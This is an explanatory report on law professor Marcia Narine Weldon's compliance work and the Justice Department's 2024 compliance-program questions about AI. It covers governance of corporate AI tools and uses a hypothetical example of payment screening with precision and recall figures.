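# Marcia Narine Weldon on AI in corporate compliance and the Justice Department's 2024 guidance

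## Who Marcia Narine Weldon is and how prosecutors judge compliance programs

Marcia Narine Weldon teaches at the University of Miami School of Law and speaks and writes on corporate compliance. She previously headed global compliance at Ryder, a Fortune 500 transport company. A compliance program is the set of policies, training, reporting channels, checks and staff a company uses to try to prevent and detect lawbreaking. When a company in the United States comes under criminal investigation, prosecutors at the Department of Justice (DOJ) examine its program before they decide what to do. The department's Criminal Division publishes the questions they use in its Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs (ECCP), and on September 23, 2024 it added questions about artificial intelligence. To be ready for a prosecutor, a company must now be able to explain how it controls its AI tools.

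### From Ryder to Miami

Weldon joined Ryder in 1999 as senior counsel for labor and employment, after clerking at the Supreme Court of New Jersey and working at two large law firms. She spent almost eighteen months as a human resources director in the supply chain division. Until May 1, 2011, she ran global compliance as a vice president at the company, which had more than 28,000 employees. She was also its chief privacy officer and deputy general counsel. She gave Congress this account of her career ten days after leaving, in *Legislative Proposals to Address the Negative Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provisions* (Narine, 2011), before she took the name Weldon.

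According to a biography, *Prof. Marcia Narine Weldon*, she also oversaw the company's work on ethics, environmental rules and employment law, its dealings with government, its corporate responsibility efforts and its management of risks across the business.

A compliance officer's daily work follows fairly closely from the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult when they punish a company. Narine told Congress that compliance officers build their programs on seven steps in the Guidelines. The company sets standards and procedures, puts a senior person in charge of them, and keeps people with a history of lawbreaking out of positions of authority. It trains employees for the risks of their particular jobs. It conducts audits and runs an anonymous reporting channel that people can use without fear of retaliation. It disciplines people consistently, including those who failed to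 notice a violation. After an offense, it changes whatever allowed the offense. To address bribery, for example, a compliance officer would write the rule on payments to officials, train the staff who deal with customs, check a sample of invoices, and investigate when somebody calls the hotline.

After Ryder, Weldon moved into teaching and public appointments. According to the biography, the Secretary of Labor appointed her to the Whistleblower Protection Advisory Committee in 2012, and she sat on Miami-Dade's ethics commission from 2014 to 2017. At Miami she directs the law school's Transactional Skills Program and teaches subjects including compliance, corporate governance and employment law. She also runs Illuminating Wisdom, a coaching and consulting firm that applies neuroscience to work, so her interest in the psychology of compliance is partly commercial.

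### What Weldon has said about AI

No post, article or talk has come to light in which Weldon discusses the AI questions that DOJ added in 2024, so the guidance itself and lawyers' commentary on it are better sources on those questions. The public record of her work on AI is a list of engagements and titles, most of them from the University of Miami's July 2025 profile, *When human decision-making meets a perfect storm*. Compliance Week, a trade publication, previewed one of the talks. *Discussing the Future of Legal Practice*, an event notice from the law firm Fox Rothschild, adds a conference at Miami, and the University of Miami School of Law's *Miami Law & AI (MiLA)* gives what appears to be its date.

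| Date | Work or event | Subject, as far as the record goes |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Article, "Establishing a Future-Proof Framework for AI Regulation" | AI regulation; the subtitle names ethics, transparency and innovation |
| March 19–20, 2025 | Compliance Week's ethics and compliance summit, Boston | Stress and ethical decisions; the preview has nothing on AI |
| March 28, apparently 2025 | Miami Law & AI Lab conference, University of Miami | AI in legal practice; no topic given for Weldon |
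| 2025 | Compliance Week's 20th anniversary conference, Washington | Leadership, neuroscience and AI |
| 2025 | Congresso de Compliance, São Paulo | Leadership, neuroscience and AI |
| 2025 | Executive Forum on Strategic Compliance, Accra | The same, with African approaches to governance |
| Fall 2025, as planned | Symposium, venue not given | Employment law and leadership as AI agents enter the workplace |
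| In preparation, July 2025 | Two chapters for a law school textbook | AI |
| In preparation, July 2025 | Article on neuroscience, behavioral economics and AI | A framework for ethical leadership |

Weldon gave the four compliance conference talks with Tiffany Archer, a lawyer and former chief compliance officer, and the two were also planning a book. In its profile, the University of Miami paraphrases the talks' common theme in general terms, saying that older models of leadership under uncertainty no longer fit a world of fast-moving AI, behavioral risk and global disruption. Weldon's direct quotes in the profile are about Africa. She said in Accra that the United States used to be "the world's compliance police officer" and that, since it no longer is, African leaders have room to shape global standards.

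The Boston preview is more specific about why people make bad decisions under pressure than about machines. Weldon and Archer named stress, decision fatigue, lack of sleep, cognitive overload and time pressure among the things that push employees toward unethical choices. Weldon told Compliance Week that under such conditions the brain produces chemicals that can weaken the motivation to behave ethically. She thinks companies that understand this can inspire lasting ethical behavior, while others merely enforce rules. The article cites no supporting study.

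One large gap is Weldon's writing for the Business Law Prof Blog, a group blog by law teachers. According to her biography, she blogs there weekly, so it would be the natural place for her to have written about AI. Tucker (2014), a library record for another contributor, lists the blog at an address on Typepad. That hosting service closed on September 30, 2025, according to the AALS's *Association of American Law Schools Welcomes TaxProf Blog*, a notice about another law blog that Typepad hosted. LawNext's *As Typepad Shuts Down, LexBlog Launches Rescue Operation* (2025) reported that the publisher LexBlog saved some 224,000 posts from 51 law professors' blogs and gave 16 of the blogs a new home. The CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's digest of business law, linked to a Business Law Prof Blog item dated November 23, 2026, so the blog is still running. Posts by Weldon on AI may well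 survive there or among those LexBlog saved.

### The 2011 testimony

Weldon's fullest statement of her views on rules for compliance staff is her congressional testimony of May 11, 2011, which was not about AI. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, offered rewards to people who took evidence of securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A subcommittee of the House Financial Services Committee held the hearing to consider proposals to change those rewards. Weldon appeared for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, but she described the views as her own and drew them largely from building Ryder's compliance program.

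Her main objection was that the law encouraged employees to bypass the company. They could report straight to the SEC without alleging that the internal channels were broken. Companies that had spent years and millions of dollars on hotlines and investigators would lose the tips those systems relied on. Companies without such systems would see no reason to build them, because they would assume that employees would report externally anyway. Weldon wanted whistleblowers to report internally first to qualify for a reward, unless they alleged that no credible independent channel existed or that the entire executive team was involved.

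Narine had four further complaints based on the same experience. The SEC did not plan to pass tips on to the company automatically, so misconduct could continue until the agency acted, and its whistleblower office still had no funding. Lawyers, auditors and compliance officers could collect rewards for reporting problems they already had a professional duty to fix, so Narine proposed an "up before out" rule for them. Wrongdoers could also collect rewards. She gave the example of an agent who is fired for paying unauthorized bribes, then reports the company for those bribes and takes a share of the fine. She also thought the protection against retaliation was so loosely drafted that a company might not know whether it could still discipline a whistleblower who stole from it or harassed a colleague.

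InvestmentNews' *House Republicans aim to reroute whistle-blowers* reported a blunter version of her view, quoting her as saying that the whistleblower provision "treats all companies like criminals." In the same article, Reuben Guttman, a plaintiffs' lawyer, replied that the bill before the subcommittee was an attempt to "gut" the provision. Rapp (2011), a University of Toledo law professor who testified at the same hearing, opened by praising the effectiveness of whistleblowing.

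The dispute is over whether outside rewards draw employees away from a company's internal reporting channel or pressure the company to run it honestly. Weldon's argument about incentives is reasonable for a company like the one she described, where the compliance department wants to hear bad news and can act on it. It is weaker when the bad news concerns the people in charge. Her exception for corrupt management required the whole executive team to be involved, so an employee who had caught a single senior executive would still have had to use the hotline, provided it was credible. The bill, as InvestmentNews described it, let anyone who found fraud involving executives go directly to the SEC. Weldon also offered no figures on how many employees bypass a working hotline. She relied on what she had seen at Ryder, interviews with employees who considered themselves whistleblowers, and conversations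 with other compliance professionals.

Much of Weldon's argument assumed that the government already treated companies more leniently if they policed themselves. She credited the 2004 revision of the Sentencing Guidelines with much of the "explosion" in compliance programs that followed. She thought the 2010 revisions strengthened this arrangement because they called for companies to find wrongdoing themselves, disclose it promptly, and give the compliance officer direct access to the board.

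### Why a compliance program counts in a criminal case

The bargain matters because American law makes it easy to convict a company. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Releases AI-Related Compliance Guidance*, a company can be criminally responsible for what its agents and employees do. In general, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Having forbidden the act is usually no defense. In 1972, a federal appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction of Hilton Hotels over a purchasing agent's threat to a supplier, even though the threat violated company policy and express instructions to the agent.

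A good compliance program can affect three decisions that prosecutors make at their discretion, though it does not make a company innocent.

- **Charges.** Prosecutors can decline the case, insist on a guilty plea, or settle for something in between. Under a non-prosecution agreement they file no charges as long as the company keeps certain promises. Under a deferred prosecution agreement they file charges and drop them after a set period if the company has behaved.
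- **Penalties.** An effective program can bring down the fine.
- **Monitors.** A monitor is an outsider, paid by the company, who checks for a period of years that promised reforms take place. A company whose program already works has a better argument that it does not need one.

Prosecutors judge the program on all three as it stood when the offense took place and again as it stands when they decide on charges, so a company that had a poor program can still benefit from improving it.

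### The ECCP and its three questions

Before 2017, companies had the Guidelines' seven steps and some general principles, but little detail on what a prosecutor would ask. DOJ's Fraud Section, the part of the Criminal Division that handles most foreign bribery and corporate fraud cases, published the first ECCP in February 2017. The Criminal Division expanded it in 2019 and revised it in 2020 and again in March 2023. In *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update*, Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues (2024) count the September 2024 text as the fifth version.

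The 2023 revision shows how the document grows. Crowell & Moring's *Putting the AI in Compliance* (2024) singles out two additions from that year. The first covers pay, including clawbacks, in which a company takes back bonuses from people involved in misconduct. The second covers messaging apps, which employees can use to do business out of the company's sight. Financial regulators were then conducting a sweep against that practice, in which they fined broker-dealers and investment firms nearly $3.6 billion between 2021 and 2024. Crowell & Moring consider the 2024 update, including its AI questions, a smaller revision than the 2023 one.

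The ECCP has been a list of questions for prosecutors in all five versions. It does not have the force of law, but companies treat it almost as a specification. Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Updates Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs Guidance* (2024) notes that companies often consult it to see whether their programs would hold up under DOJ's scrutiny. ACC Docket's *The Promise and the Peril*, written for in-house lawyers, calls it the criterion that DOJ and others have used since 2017. The 2024 text was still in use in March 2026, when Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar (2026) based their advice to companies on it in *AI and Corporate Compliance*.

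Since 2019 the document has had three basic questions, and the detailed ones sit beneath them.

*Is the program well designed?* Prosecutors begin with the risk assessment, the company's documented review of where it could break the law, how likely that is and how serious it would be. A company that sells to foreign governments through local agents faces a bribery risk that a domestic retailer does not, and its policies and training should address that risk. Prosecutors also look at reporting channels, checks on outside partners and how the company handles acquisitions.

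Prosecutors ask whether a compliance program has the resources and authority to function. A sound policy manual does little good if the compliance officer has no budget, no access to data and no way to reach the board. Prosecutors examine how senior managers behave, how independent the compliance staff are, and whether pay and discipline reinforce the rules. They also look for the direct line to the board that Weldon described in 2011.

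To judge whether a program works in practice, prosecutors look at what the company's audits found, how it investigated complaints, whether it traced misconduct to a root cause and what it then changed. A violation does not by itself prove that the program failed, since no program prevents every violation. A company that caught the problem early and reported it is in a far better position than one that learned of it from a subpoena.

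DOJ kept this structure in 2024 and put most of the new AI questions under design, in the passage on risk assessment.

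## What the 2024 guidance asks about AI, and how Weldon reads it

In March 2024 Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, announced that prosecutors judging a compliance program would consider how well the company manages the risk of AI misuse. Hockeimer, Cohen and colleagues (2024) told clients in *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Pilot Program and Cracks Down on AI Misuse* that the announcement also included tougher sentencing for people and companies that misuse AI, and a program to pay whistleblowers from money the government recovers. The law firm Shearman saw the AI measures as part of the federal response to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

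Nicole Argentieri, who then led the Criminal Division, presented the revised guidance in a speech on September 23, 2024. In the speech, carried in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*, she said Monaco had directed the division to add the risks of "disruptive technology" to the ECCP. She described additions on AI, whistleblowers, and the data and technology available to compliance staff.

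### What counts as AI

DOJ took its very broad definition of AI from a White House budget office memo about federal agencies' own use of the technology. The definition covers systems that learn from data, systems that perform tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, and software agents that pursue goals. It includes generative AI, and it also includes small statistical models that learn from examples, because DOJ considers no system too simple to qualify. A tool is still AI even if a person approves everything it produces.

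The definition excludes robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed steps, such as copying invoice details from one system to another) and other systems that only follow rules people wrote. It therefore doesn't cover a rule that flags every payment above $10,000, but it does cover a model that has learned from past payments which ones look suspicious. A company would gain little from arguing over whether its system counts as AI, though, since many of the questions also cover other new technologies.

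### The AI questions in order

Most of the new questions are in one paragraph on emerging risks in the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). The department does not list the documents that would satisfy a prosecutor, but the wording gives a fair idea of what they are. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Expects Companies to Minimize Risk of AI Blunders, Misconduct* (2024) advised companies to work through the questions in a written risk assessment.

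Suppose a manufacturer sells through foreign distributors and uses an AI tool to set their discounts. Large discounts are a well-known way to fund bribes, because the distributor can resell at the normal price and pay the difference to officials. The ECCP names excessive discounts as a high-risk area.

**Emerging risks.** Prosecutors ask whether the company has a process for identifying the risks of new technology, and how it assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law. The manufacturer would want a dated assessment from before the launch that identifies bribery as a risk, and an update made when the sales team began using the tool in new countries. An assessment written after it received a subpoena would show little about the program at the time of the offense.

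DOJ next asks whether the company manages AI risk as part of enterprise risk management, the process by which senior managers track serious threats to the business. Useful evidence would include a company-wide risk register that lists the discount tool and board papers showing that directors discussed it. DOJ also asks how the company governs AI in both its commercial business and its compliance program, so a record of who approved the tool, and for what use, would help.

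**Unintended harm and misuse** are separate questions, and the tool could fail on either. It might learn that big discounts win contracts in a certain country without detecting that bribes are the reason. A salesperson might invent a competitor's offer to get a bigger discount. DOJ asks about "deliberate or reckless misuse", including by insiders. The manufacturer could show caps on discounts, a log of who entered which figures, and a record of what it did when it caught somebody cheating.

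**Reliability.** Prosecutors ask what controls ensure that the tool is trustworthy, lawful and used only for its intended purpose. In the part of the ECCP on whether a program works in practice, they also ask whether the company tests its AI and how quickly it can correct decisions that conflict with the company's values. A vendor's certificate would be weak evidence. Test results that include the failures would be better, especially with dates showing when the company noticed and fixed each problem. Tsao, Luskin and Lammers (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Corporate Compliance Programs*, warn companies not to expect leniency when an AI compliance tool's failure leads to a violation.

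**Human baseline.** DOJ asks what "baseline of human decision-making" the company uses to assess AI, but does not explain further. The manufacturer could compare the tool with what its sales managers used to do, what its best manager would do, or what its policy requires. Past practice is a poor standard if managers used to approve corrupt discounts. Pillsbury, another law firm, takes the question to include monitoring for bias and inaccuracy. The most persuasive evidence would probably be a comparison of the tool's error rate with that of experienced reviewers who judged the same past cases without seeing its answers.

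The last two questions in the paragraph are how the company enforces accountability for AI use and how it trains employees. For accountability, the manufacturer needs to name a manager responsible for the tool and keep records of what happened when people broke the rules. For training, attendance sheets alone would be weak evidence. Under another part of the ECCP, prosecutors ask whether employees learned the material and whether it changed their behavior, so the manufacturer should be able to show that salespeople now question odd discounts.

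### Data, technology and whistleblowers

The additions on data apply to compliance departments whether or not they use AI. The Department of Justice now asks whether compliance staff know what data the company has and can get it within a reasonable time. It also asks how the company checks the quality of that data and how it measures the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of its analytical models.

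The choice of measure matters because misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of the manufacturer's 10,000 discounts are improper, and a model flags 400 discounts, 80 of them improper. Its recall, the share of improper discounts it catches, is 80 percent. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 20 percent. Human reviewers who flag 150 discounts and catch 60 improper ones have lower recall (60 percent) and higher precision (40 percent). Accuracy, the share of all discounts classified correctly, is nearly useless here. A company that reports only accuracy could make a worthless tool look excellent, because a model that never flagged anything would score 99 percent, compared with 96.6 percent for this one.

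Another new question is how the technology a company uses to find business compares with the technology it uses to detect risk. If sales has an AI pricing tool and compliance has a quarterly spreadsheet, a prosecutor may well ask why. DOJ sets no ratio between the two, but current officials still emphasize funding. Appel (2026), in *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*, reported that A. Tysen Duva, head of the Criminal Division, told a conference on October 28, 2026 that it was critically important for boards and senior executives to approve ample resources for compliance.

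Kingsley, Hitchcock and colleagues (2024), in *Important Whistleblower Protection and AI Risk Management Updates*, rank whistleblowing and AI as the update's two main priorities. Prosecutors now ask whether a company rewards or discourages internal reporting, whether it has an anti-retaliation policy, and whether it treats an employee who took part in misconduct but reported it differently from one who kept quiet. The update came less than two months after DOJ formally launched its whistleblower pilot, as Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program* pointed out.

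One of these questions is whether companies train employees on external whistleblower programs as well as internal channels. It is in some tension with Weldon's 2011 argument for reporting internally first. A company that trained employees only on its hotline would now have to explain to DOJ why it left out the external programs.

### Weldon on AI governance

Weldon's most relevant remarks are in Law Insider's *Legal Education, Evolved*, a podcast she seems to have recorded in 2025, shortly after her trip to Ghana. When the host asked about ethical blind spots in legal uses of AI, Weldon didn't mention DOJ, but her answer raised many of the same issues as its guidance.

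Weldon's main complaint is that companies settle for the appearance of control. She calls this "optical ethics by design", a play on "privacy by design", which means building privacy into a product from the start. Companies have lawyers write a policy and run the training, and they add a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the AI's output. Weldon says this is "really not enough", partly because people do not know what "human in the loop" means. She wants to know who audits and monitors the arrangement, what incentives employees have to use AI or avoid it, and who will stop a project regardless of the profit.

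DOJ's question about a human baseline supports her on this. If the manufacturer answers that a manager approves every discount, it has shown that a human is present, but not that the manager catches any problems.

Weldon would involve lawyers from the start. She says they often arrive at the end, when the business side has settled everything and wants them to "paper the deal". She has spoken to in-house lawyers at major corporations who had no part in the AI governance going on elsewhere in their companies. DOJ's question about enterprise risk management would expose that kind of separation. Weldon also tells lawyers to learn what AI can and cannot do for their clients.

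Weldon advises supervising AI like a junior associate, whose work a senior lawyer would check. Checking is difficult because the output can look finished when it is not. People have brought her contracts they made with ChatGPT, and she has needed three hours to fix them. An inexperienced reviewer might have approved them. So a company needs reviewers who could have done the work themselves, and Weldon worries that young lawyers who depend on AI will never get that experience. If she is right, the human baseline could get worse over time.

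Weldon goes well beyond the ECCP in places, including human rights, the environmental cost of AI and its effect on jobs. Her example is a client that could use AI to cut 90 percent of its workforce. The cuts may be legal, and she accepts that the decision belongs to the client, but she thinks the lawyer should at least ask whether the client has considered the consequences. DOJ focuses on compliance with the law and considers ethics mainly through the company's own code of conduct and values. Its AI questions don't require a company to promise to protect jobs, but a company that has made that promise in its code might have to explain layoffs that break it.

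Weldon and DOJ also differ on what should happen after a failure. In the ECCP, DOJ treats root cause analysis, an inquiry into why misconduct happened, as a hallmark of a working program, and then asks whom the company disciplined. Weldon thinks such an analysis makes people defensive and less willing to learn from mistakes, though she cites neurobiology for this only in passing. Her concern still matters in practice for AI, because a company will correct a bad decision sooner if the employee who approved it feels safe admitting the error. A company under investigation cannot skip the analysis, but it could review honest mistakes without blame and reserve discipline for misuse.

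### Did DOJ make compliance departments responsible for AI safety?

The update surprised some compliance officers. Nicodemus, the editor-in-chief of Compliance Week, wrote that the questions appeared to make compliance teams responsible for the safe use of AI across their companies while the technology was still very new. He reported that many in the field believed DOJ was taking a position because Congress seemed unwilling to pass a law.

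The complaint has some merit. The ECCP is a test of compliance programs, so compliance officers will usually have to assemble the answers. Answering the questions about reliability takes technical skills many of them lack. DOJ also went beyond crime when it asked about AI decisions that conflict with a company's values.

But the wording does not put the compliance department in charge. DOJ asks what "the company" does about AI, and its question about enterprise risk management suggests a role for senior executives. Engineers can test the discount tool and a sales executive can be responsible for it, as long as the compliance department has enough access and authority to check their work. A company that gave compliance the whole job without engineers or a budget would do badly on the ECCP's questions about resources.

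The guidance is also non-binding. DOJ describes the questions as "neither a checklist nor a formula" and accepts that some will be irrelevant in a given case. A company does not break the law by lacking a human baseline, and prosecutors ask about one only when they are already investigating a possible crime. Companies still face pressure, because a bad answer can count against them in a criminal case. The objection therefore applies more to companies that give compliance staff the work without the resources to do it than to DOJ's text.

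### Where things stand in December 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but the AI questions were still in use in spring 2026. Mondaq reported at the time that Marnee Rand of the Justice Department had advised companies at a March conference to start improving their programs once they understand the root cause, well before settlement talks.

The rules on what a company gets for cooperating have changed more. On March 10, 2026, DOJ issued its first department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy. According to JD Supra's *One Policy For All*, it replaced the separate enforcement policies of DOJ's divisions and the US Attorneys' offices, except in antitrust cases. According to Paul Weiss's comparison with the 2025 policy, prosecutors must now explain in a settlement why the company received the cooperation credit it did, and must take the company's size, sophistication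 and finances into account when they assess its cooperation. Under the 2025 policy, a company's finances were considered only if it claimed they prevented it from cooperating, and it had to prove that claim.

DOJ has also created a National Fraud Enforcement Division. In Law360's *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves, And What It Doesn't*, lawyers at Gibson Dunn warned that overlapping mandates could lead to parallel investigations by prosecutors who disagree. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reported that a memo instructs the division's prosecutors to follow the department's broader policies on companies. Appel (2026) reported in October, in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*, that the division will have its own whistleblower program. The ECCP belongs to the Criminal Division, so it is less certain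 how closely the new division will follow the ECCP's AI questions.

The biggest change for AI came on December 3, when the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", or SI. Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) explains that SI is the department's term for advanced AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes a nine-page memo in which DOJ says it will not be a "general regulator" of AI and is not creating a new legal regime. The department expects rigorous internal controls and wants companies to find and fix problems quickly.

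Much of this continues the 2024 questions about testing and correction, but with a more operational emphasis. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reported that officials highlighted controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring of their impact and independent testing. The 2024 text has no separate questions about agents, although its definition of AI covers them. It is not yet clear whether the memo replaces the 2024 AI questions or supplements them, so a company would be prudent to prepare for both.

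No public case is known to have depended on a company's answers to the 2024 questions. Lawyers at McGuireWoods wrote in March 2026 that, without a comprehensive federal AI law, companies faced a risky and unpredictable enforcement environment, and drew lessons from three recent federal developments. Settlements may not soon show how much the answers matter, because the new duty to explain credit covers a company's cooperation, and prosecutors could still leave out what they thought of its AI controls.

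## Governing a company's AI and using AI for compliance work

Weldon gave advice on the podcast but not a procedure, so the steps below come mainly from ACC Docket and from Blikshteyn and colleagues, who wrote for companies preparing for DOJ's questions. Her questions about audits, incentives and who would stop a profitable project are most useful for seeing how those steps go wrong.

### Governing the company's AI

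**Listing the tools.** ACC Docket advises a company with little AI governance to start with an inventory, so that it can deal with its worst exposure before starting on anything that takes longer. The inventory should record what each tool does, who uses it and what data it receives. Blikshteyn and colleagues want it to include "shadow AI", the tools employees use without the company's knowledge. A questionnaire will miss many of these, since people rarely volunteer that they have broken a rule, and many don't think of a new button in their email program as AI. The company will probably find more of them by checking expense claims and network logs.

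A post on the Compliance Podcast Network, drawing on an article by three authors at the investment firm Wellington Management, suggests a good test of the finished list. Someone at the company should be able to identify each AI system, say what it does and what data it can access, and name the person accountable for its failures.

**Ranking the uses by risk.** ACC Docket's next step is to check whether each use makes operational and financial sense. This check is worth doing, but a dangerous tool can easily pass it. The manufacturer's discount tool described earlier might win contracts and pay for itself in a month, yet still fund bribes. A company therefore also needs to rank the uses by legal risk and apply stricter checks to the riskiest ones.

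Liu (2026), in *Companies Can Tackle AI Compliance by Using Multipart Framework*, offers a way to handle the legal side of AI governance. Jurisdiction and industry determine which rules matter. The company's role explains why it has a particular duty, since a firm that builds a model may have different obligations from one that buys it. The category of risk helps determine the kind of control the company needs. Liu argues that companies can fit a new law into this structure instead of starting again each time.

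Rankings tend to fail when people confuse risk with technical sophistication. Blikshteyn and colleagues point to cases over software that screens rental applicants and software that helps competitors set prices. DOJ's position was that discrimination and price fixing are still illegal when a company uses an algorithm. A manager might well have ranked both tools as low-risk because screening and pricing are ordinary business functions.

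Every tool should have a **named owner** who answers for it. ACC Docket recommends making one or more people responsible for AI governance across the company. The usual weakness is that the owner has a title but no power. Asking Weldon's question about who will stop a project is a quick way to check for this. If the head of sales owns the discount tool and earns a bonus on contracts won with it, somebody outside sales needs the authority to switch it off.

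Blikshteyn and colleagues recommend that a company's AI policy cover acceptable and prohibited uses, approvals for new tools, data handling, and documentation. ACC Docket also warns against putting personal or confidential information into AI systems. Taken literally, that would rule out many of the tools companies buy, including any that read contracts or hotline reports. A more practical policy would specify which tools may receive which data, whom employees should ask about a new tool, and when they can expect an answer. Response times matter because employees who wait months for approval will use chatbots on their phones instead.

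**Training.** ACC Docket recommends teaching employees the acceptable uses of AI and the approval process. Corporate Board Member's *The Board's New AI Mandate* recommends treating every employee as a manager of AI, since even junior staff now supervise "digital interns". Under that approach, employees need to learn how to give a tool the right context, check its work and escalate problems. The same article says companies spend too much on tools and too little on training.

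This is close to Weldon's junior associate comparison and has the same difficulty with inexperienced reviewers. Her conference work at least suggests a format. Compliance Week's *All Marcia Narine Weldon articles* lists a summit panel that planned to use interactive exercises, real cases and DOJ guidance to prepare people for high-pressure situations. An annual slideshow would not create that kind of pressure, so a good exercise for the manufacturer would be a large discount request that arrives an hour before the quarter closes, with the AI tool recommending approval.

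**Vetting vendors.** A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *The AI Questions That Keep Legal Departments Awake at Night* assesses AI vendors much like other vendors, by their reputation and their openness about their products. In the same article, Devika Kornbacher of Clifford Chance warns that companies whose only protection is the contract are "in trouble". A contract can make the vendor pay for some of the damage, but it cannot transfer the company's criminal liability. It is more useful if it lets the company run its own tests, see the logs and get notice before the vendor changes the model. Without that notice, the company may have tested a version it no longer uses.

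Mondaq's *Ethical leadership in the AI era* reports that nearly 40 percent of participants at a 2025 forum for compliance professionals named vendor oversight and third-party risk as their most vulnerable area. The poll covered only people at the forum, so it is weak evidence about companies in general. One participant described a site visit that revealed a background-check company was operating out of a repurposed grocery store.

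**Monitoring** should produce dated test results and a record of how people responded to them. Blikshteyn and colleagues recommend regular testing and checks for bias and drift, in which a tool performs worse as conditions diverge from its training data. They also want audit trails that preserve human accountability for decisions made with AI, and a procedure for investigating incidents.

Many companies use an outside framework to organize this work. The best known are the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that companies can be certified against. Blikshteyn and colleagues think using them may help a company show good faith in an investigation. That seems plausible, although a certificate for the management system is weak evidence that a particular tool works.

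It is harder to prove that human review has any effect. Compliance Podcast Network's *AI in the Audit Room* describes an imaginary company that has a policy, completed training, human review and an approval dashboard for the board, and asks what evidence shows that the review changed anything. Weldon's phrase "optical ethics by design" fits this company well. The post also discusses an audit program, from ECI Compliance Week and the software company Workiva, that links 14 controls to specific tests and evidence. One simple check is how often reviewers overrule the tool. If managers have approved 3,000 recommended discounts in a row, either the tool is excellent or the managers aren't reading its recommendations.

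**Reporting to the board.** WilmerHale's *AI In the Public Interest* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 66 percent of boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, and one in three said it was not on their agenda. Investors, however, are pressing companies to address AI. WilmerHale also cites a finding that AI-related shareholder proposals at S&P 500 companies more than quadrupled in a year.

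Weldon has not published a model board report, although the University of Miami says she intends her research on neuroscience and AI to guide board members, among others. Her podcast questions imply that a useful report would cover the riskiest uses, the latest test results, the incidents, and any project that somebody stopped or tried to stop. A dashboard that shows every item as green gives directors nothing to ask about. Rob Chesnut, a former general counsel of Airbnb, told Bloomberg Law that many boards have no AI expert, so the report also has to make sense to a director who has never used the tool.

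### Using AI for compliance work

Lisa LeCointe-Cephas of the law firm DLA Piper used to search emails by hand for evidence of bribery. In 2024 she told a conference that a model could now do this easily, and compared it to "setting millions of first-year law students" on the task (Appel, 2024). The comparison is apt, but it is also a reason for caution, because no sensible company would let first-year law students decide whether somebody had paid a bribe.

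The table shows a sensible division of labor for five common uses.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening third parties | Names, owners, addresses, sanctions lists, news reports | Possible matches and a risk score | A compliance officer, on whether to investigate or refuse the partner |
| Monitoring payments | Invoices, bank details, approvals, past payments | Flags, ideally with reasons | A trained reviewer, on whether to release, hold or escalate |
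| Sorting hotline reports | The text of the report, past cases | A topic, an urgency rating and a suggested investigator | An investigator who has read the report |
| Tracking rule changes | New laws and guidance, the company's policies | A summary and a list of policies that may need changes | A lawyer, on what the rule requires |
| Tailoring training | Job, country, test results, common questions | Lessons for each group | Compliance staff, on what employees receive |

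**Third parties.** Screening software compares a potential partner with lists and records. It will flag innocent people who share a name with someone on a sanctions list, and it may miss a sanctioned owner who hides behind a relative or a shell company. It also depends on informative records. The background-check company may have had a valid registration and a real address, and someone had to visit to discover that it was in a grocery store.

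ACC Docket says AI can be useful for finding patterns across hotline reports and questions. Fifty questions about the same gift rule, for example, may mean that the rule is unclear. Using AI to sort individual reports is riskier. A frightened employee may write two vague sentences about a senior manager, and a model trained on past cases could give them a low priority because vague reports seldom proved useful. Most companies could have a person read every report and use the model only to decide the reading order.

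That would also help with the internal reporting Weldon argued for in 2011, since an employee who suspects that software closes complaints before anyone reads them has a good reason to skip the hotline.

AI is attractive for tracking rule changes because there are so many new rules, and a lawyer who reads the original can usually catch the AI's mistakes easily. A model might summarize a proposal as though it were already in force, or overlook an exemption. A tool could have alerted the manufacturer to DOJ's December 2026 memo on super intelligence within minutes, for example, but a lawyer would still have to judge how the memo affects the 2024 questions.

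Software can give a customs clerk in one country different compliance training from a salesperson in another. ACC Docket also suggests a chatbot that answers employees' first questions about company policy. It recommends that companies test the chatbot rigorously before release, make it cite the policies it relied on, and have it remind employees that they remain responsible for complying. The reminder is sensible, but a company will still find it awkward to discipline a salesperson for making a payment that its own chatbot said was fine.

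ACC Docket also recommends AI for the early stages of an investigation, such as searching emails, finding connections between documents and preparing interview outlines. It advises compliance staff not to rely exclusively on AI for any of these tasks.

### Payment screening: a hypothetical example

The numbers here are hypothetical because no known test from 2025 or 2026 reports error rates for a working compliance tool. Suppose the manufacturer makes 10,000 payments a month, of which 50 are improper. Its tool catches 90 percent of the improper payments and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

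| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Proper | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 90 percent of improper payments (its recall), but only 45 of its 244 flags are correct, a precision of about 18 percent. Proper payments outnumber improper ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

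The tool still makes the reviewers' work much more efficient. They would expect to find about one improper payment among 244 picked at random, but the 244 that the tool flagged include 45.

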